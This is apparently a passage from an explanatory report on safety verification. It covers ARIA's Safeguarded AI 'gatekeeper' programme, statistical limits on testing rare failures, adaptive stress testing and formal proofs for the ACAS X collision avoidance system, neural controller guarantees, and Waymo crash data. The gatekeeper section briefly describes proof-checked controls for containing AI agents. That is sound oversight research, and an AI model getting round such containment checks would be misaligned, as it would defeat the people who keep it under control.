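The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as director, to test whether this approach could work. Its first thesis called for a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after a program had checked a proof of its safety. One part of the programme would build languages and tools for models, specifications and proofs. Another would use machine learning to write models and train controllers that a program could verify. A third would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid or managing clinical trials, and show that they could outperform existing operations.

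Dalrymple also wanted competing developers to agree to use powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. He calculated that they might agree if the work took less than 15 years and captured more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

The plan changed in late 2025. In an interview with ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the machine-learning part had ended before ARIA selected the main research team. General AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway, so the programme would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. ARIA later also dropped the planned second phase, on applications to physical systems. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes this to rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.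 The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer alternative to open access.

Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a second thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that £18 million intended for machine learning has gone to the tools instead. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA, £22 million will go to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on Android devices and systems for containing AI agents.

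This work has a precedent in an earlier US military programme, in which software with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with a crew aboard. But such proofs have taken a great deal of skilled labour, which AI might now supply.

Software is also the easiest place to apply the approach. A program's rules are exact, so a model of it can be very accurate, although attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Ammann leaves power grids, transport and medical devices for later. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can make proofs much easier to produce, but not that anyone can write a model and a specification good enough for a general agent in the physical world. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions behind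 them, which people still have to read and judge.

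## Testing whether the finished planner is safe enough

Whether or not a planner comes with a proof, the designer has to test the finished system. For the vehicle, the tests could go in this order:

1. Specification: compare the failure set with accident reports, and look for harms it leaves out, such as hitting a pedestrian.
2. Model: measure the error in the predicted stopping distance on the plans that the planner actually chooses.
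3. Choice of plan: evaluate the same candidate plans in the model and in an independent simulator, and count how often the planner picks one that the simulator shows to be unsafe.
4. Behaviour: run the complete vehicle and count collisions, near misses and interventions by the safety filter.
5. Record in use: keep counting after release, and repeat the earlier tests whenever the system changes.

Wang and colleagues call the last four kinds of evidence model-level, planning-level, behaviour-level and operational-level.

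### What each level leaves open

Whether a small model error matters depends on the situation. If the vehicle is 50 m from the wall at 10 m/s, a 2 m error in the predicted stopping distance hardly affects what the vehicle should do next. At the same speed but 11 m from the wall, that error can make an unrecoverable state look recoverable. Wang and colleagues call an error *decision-critical* if it changes a safety-relevant choice, such as which plans count as admissible. The average prediction error doesn't show how many errors are decision-critical.

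The third test does, but only for the plans it includes. If every candidate is unsafe, the planner can rank them perfectly and still choose one that causes a crash. The simulator also has to be independent of the model. If both represent the brakes as dry, the test won't reveal that a plan fails in the rain.

The designer needs to test the planner in complete runs, because the vehicle can act too late even when the planner chooses well. A run without a collision doesn't show that the model's predictions were right, because the safety filter may have corrected for its errors. The designer should also report how often the vehicle reaches its target.

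A short trial can't answer some questions about use over months. Two monitors could each detect 95% of dangerous approaches at 10 m/s, but one might raise the alarm 12 m from the wall, which leaves room to stop, and the other at 9 m, which is too late. Updating the model can also invalidate the filter's calibration. Wang and colleagues recommend setting a pass mark in advance, then running the old and new versions on the same fixed cases and on newly discovered hazards. They also recommend checking that the operator can restore the old version in time.

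### How many runs a rare failure takes

If a planner fails with probability p in each run, the chance of no failure in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n runs without a failure, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 runs. The exact limit is a little lower when n is very small. For ten runs, a typical number for a robot experiment, it is 26%.

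To show a failure rate below one in a million, the designer needs about three million stops without a failure. At 10 s each, they would take almost a year of continuous testing. If the vehicle fails once in n stops, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the designer needs about 4.7 million stops in all. Even a planner ten times safer than required has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the first three million stops.

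These figures apply to one version of the planner in one mix of conditions. If the designer fixes the fault behind a failure, the earlier runs tested a different system. If only 1% of the stops are on ice, three million stops include 30,000 icy ones, which can show only that the failure rate on ice is below one in 10,000.

The designer can sometimes reduce the number of tests needed by testing only the conditions in which the planner might fail. If ice occurs on 1% of trips and the designer can prove that dry stops never fail, 30,000 stops on ice without a failure are enough to show an overall failure rate below one in a million. A thousand simulated vehicles could complete three million stops in about eight hours, but those tests would only limit the failure rate in the simulator.

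### Searching for the most likely failure

Random tests of a good planner consist almost entirely of runs in which nothing goes wrong. *Adaptive stress testing* instead searches for the disturbances that make the system fail, and prefers likely ones. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, write the problem as

maximise P(s₀, x₀, …, sₜ, xₜ) subject to sₜ in F

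where the x's are disturbances, such as gusts or the movements of other drivers, and F is the failure set. A reinforcement-learning algorithm controls the disturbances. At each step its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest total belongs to the most likely failure.

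Suppose the vehicle crashes if its brakes suddenly lose most of their force, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. It also crashes if it meets three slippery patches in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The total log-probability is ln 0.0001 = −9.2 for the brake failure and 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9 for the slippery patches, so a successful search reports the slippery patches, which are more likely.

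Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that looks up its advisories in a precomputed table. Their search tried many sequences of disturbances and returned most often to the beginnings that looked promising. It had no access to the internal state of ACAS X and controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which let it replay the start of an encounter and vary the rest.

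The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X issued an advisory but before the pilot responded, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft. Other cases involved very fast turns, sudden dives, or pilots who first did the opposite of what ACAS X advised. Ordinary random simulation found no near mid-air collisions in the same computing time.

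With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages, and ACAS X told them all to follow the same vertical speed. The developers already knew of this rare problem, which also affected the older TCAS, and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which a later ACAS X prototype failed and TCAS did not. They found 28 such cases, from 10 encounters. A search for cases in which TCAS failed and the prototype did not found 39, from 22 encounters. ACAS X gives fewer unnecessary alerts partly because it waits longer before alerting, which sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast.

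The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions were already dangerous and the search chose the disturbances. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay. Koren and colleagues point out that if the search finds the most likely failure, every other failure path is at most as likely. But the total probability of failure can be much higher, since a million different paths with a probability of one in a billion each add up to one in 1,000.

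### Proofs about ACAS X

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) first worked out the positions and speeds at which each advisory is safe, then compared these *safe regions* with the table.

An advisory may tell a pilot to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft/s. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 ft/s². Starting from level flight, the aircraft takes 3.1 s to reach the required speed and gains 39 ft in that time. After 10 s it is 211 ft higher. If another aircraft at the original altitude comes within 500 ft horizontally at that moment, the advisory has worked, because the vertical separation is more than 100 ft. If the pilot flies level for 5 s before responding, the gain is only 86 ft and the advisory fails.

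The team described the encounter as a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous motion with separate decisions such as issuing an advisory. With a theorem prover, they proved that no near collision can occur as long as every advisory is in its safe region and the pilot complies. The proof covers any number of successive advisories and every permitted way of following them. It assumes that:

- the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed
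- the pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed
- ACAS X knows all positions and speeds exactly
- the pilot responds within a set delay and with at least the assumed acceleration.

The comparison covered all 648.6 billion grid points of the table. With a 3 s pilot delay, the advisory was either safe or impossible to improve on at 97.7% of them. The other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where a different advisory would have been provably safe.

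In one encounter, with an immediate response assumed, the pilot was climbing at 3,000 ft per minute towards an aircraft 1,200 ft higher that was descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, the aircraft would have passed about 1,000 ft apart vertically. Following the table's advisory not to climb reduced the separation to 67 ft. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

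The 2.3% isn't an accident rate, because the grid has more points in dangerous areas and isn't weighted by how often each situation occurs. Many counterexamples may also be false alarms, since ACAS X could still correct its advice a few seconds later. But the check left out the penalties that ACAS X adds during flight, and the states between grid points. ACAS X interpolates between these points and can choose an advisory that isn't the best at any of them.

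Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. They treated the two pilots as players in a game and proved that, from certain states, the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The proof still requires limits on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, and it doesn't show that the ACAS X table would recommend such a manoeuvre to the first pilot.

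Such proofs can carry over to new versions of the software. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) transfers the original safety theorem to the explicit formula for the safe region, which Jeannin and colleagues had used to check the table.

### Guarantees for neural controllers

A neural network can replace a table like the one in ACAS X and use a thousandth of the storage. But it gives an advisory for every state in a continuous range, so nobody can check the states one by one.

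*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) calculates a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach. If this set contains no near collisions, the network is safe as long as the aircraft stay within the assumed limits on acceleration and turning. The answer is yes or no, so one extremely unlikely path to a collision is enough for the network to fail the test.

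Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, calculated a limit on the probability instead. They divided the states into cells and used a verification program to find every advisory that the network might give in each cell. The limit for a cell c is

P(c) = max over these advisories of (sum over outcomes i of pᵢ × the highest P in any cell that outcome i can reach)

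with P = 1 for a near collision. Taking the worst advisory and the worst next cell ensures that the result is never too low. It can be far too high, however. In a simplified version of the problem, the first limit was 100%. Splitting the cells near dangerous states reduced it to about 3%.

The calculation for the full problem took about 10 days. It showed that the probability of a near collision is below 6.05% from any state in the model's range that is 40 s away from losing horizontal separation. This limit is for the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending fast, and the model assumes that pilots accelerate the wrong way 20% of the time after an advisory. The networks were only loosely based on ACAS X, and the method can't handle controllers that take images as input.

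Verification can also find specific faults. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a method that either proves a neural network controller safe or lists all the counterexamples. In one counterexample, a pilot had been advised to climb. The network then issued an advisory to descend, and a near collision followed 6 s later.

### A good average and a closed road

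By 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had a longer record than any of the test programmes described above could provide. Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

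Suppose also that the cars come to a road closed for construction once every million miles and always drive into it, but injure someone only one time in 100. This fault causes about three of the 20 crashes over the whole distance, so the total still looks good. The total leaves out the other times the cars entered a closed road, because nobody was hurt. To find the problem, an analyst would have to count how many closures the cars came to and how many they entered.

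Even if a kind of crash never happens in 300 million miles of driving, by the 3/n rule its true rate could still be as high as one per 100 million miles. The rule also assumes that runs are independent, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same place.

Such counts also don't show which part of the system is at fault. A car can enter a closure because it fails to detect the barriers, has an outdated map, predicts badly or lacks a suitable rule. Wang and colleagues note that you can't tell from a bad outcome alone which of these errors came first.

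### Which claims have closed-loop evidence

Evidence from complete runs is still limited for learned world models. Wang and colleagues' October 2026 review of 163 works concludes that many studies show a failure in the model or the planner, but fewer follow that failure through to the system's actions and later updates. The table gives some of the review's assessments.

| Claim | Evidence in the review |
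|---|---|
| Planning or training with predicted safety costs reduces violations | Closed-loop tests, mostly in simulation |
| Real robots can learn tasks with a world model | Closed-loop tests on robots, which don't show that exploration became safer |
| A gap between predicted and observed states reveals anomalies | Controlled tests during operation, some on physical systems, which don't show that the system then recovers |
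| Predicting which space will be occupied helps a car plan its route | Comparisons with recorded drives, without letting the model drive |
| A system stays safe through repeated updates | Very little direct evidence |

Safety filters and backup controllers have stronger closed-loop results, including some on real robots. But many of those studies used assumed dynamics or did not isolate the effect of a learned world model, so their results may not hold for a planner that relies on one. Wang and colleagues found no single evaluation that covered the accuracy of the model's internal state, its ranking of alternative plans, physical harm, the timing of interventions and the ability to undo a faulty update.
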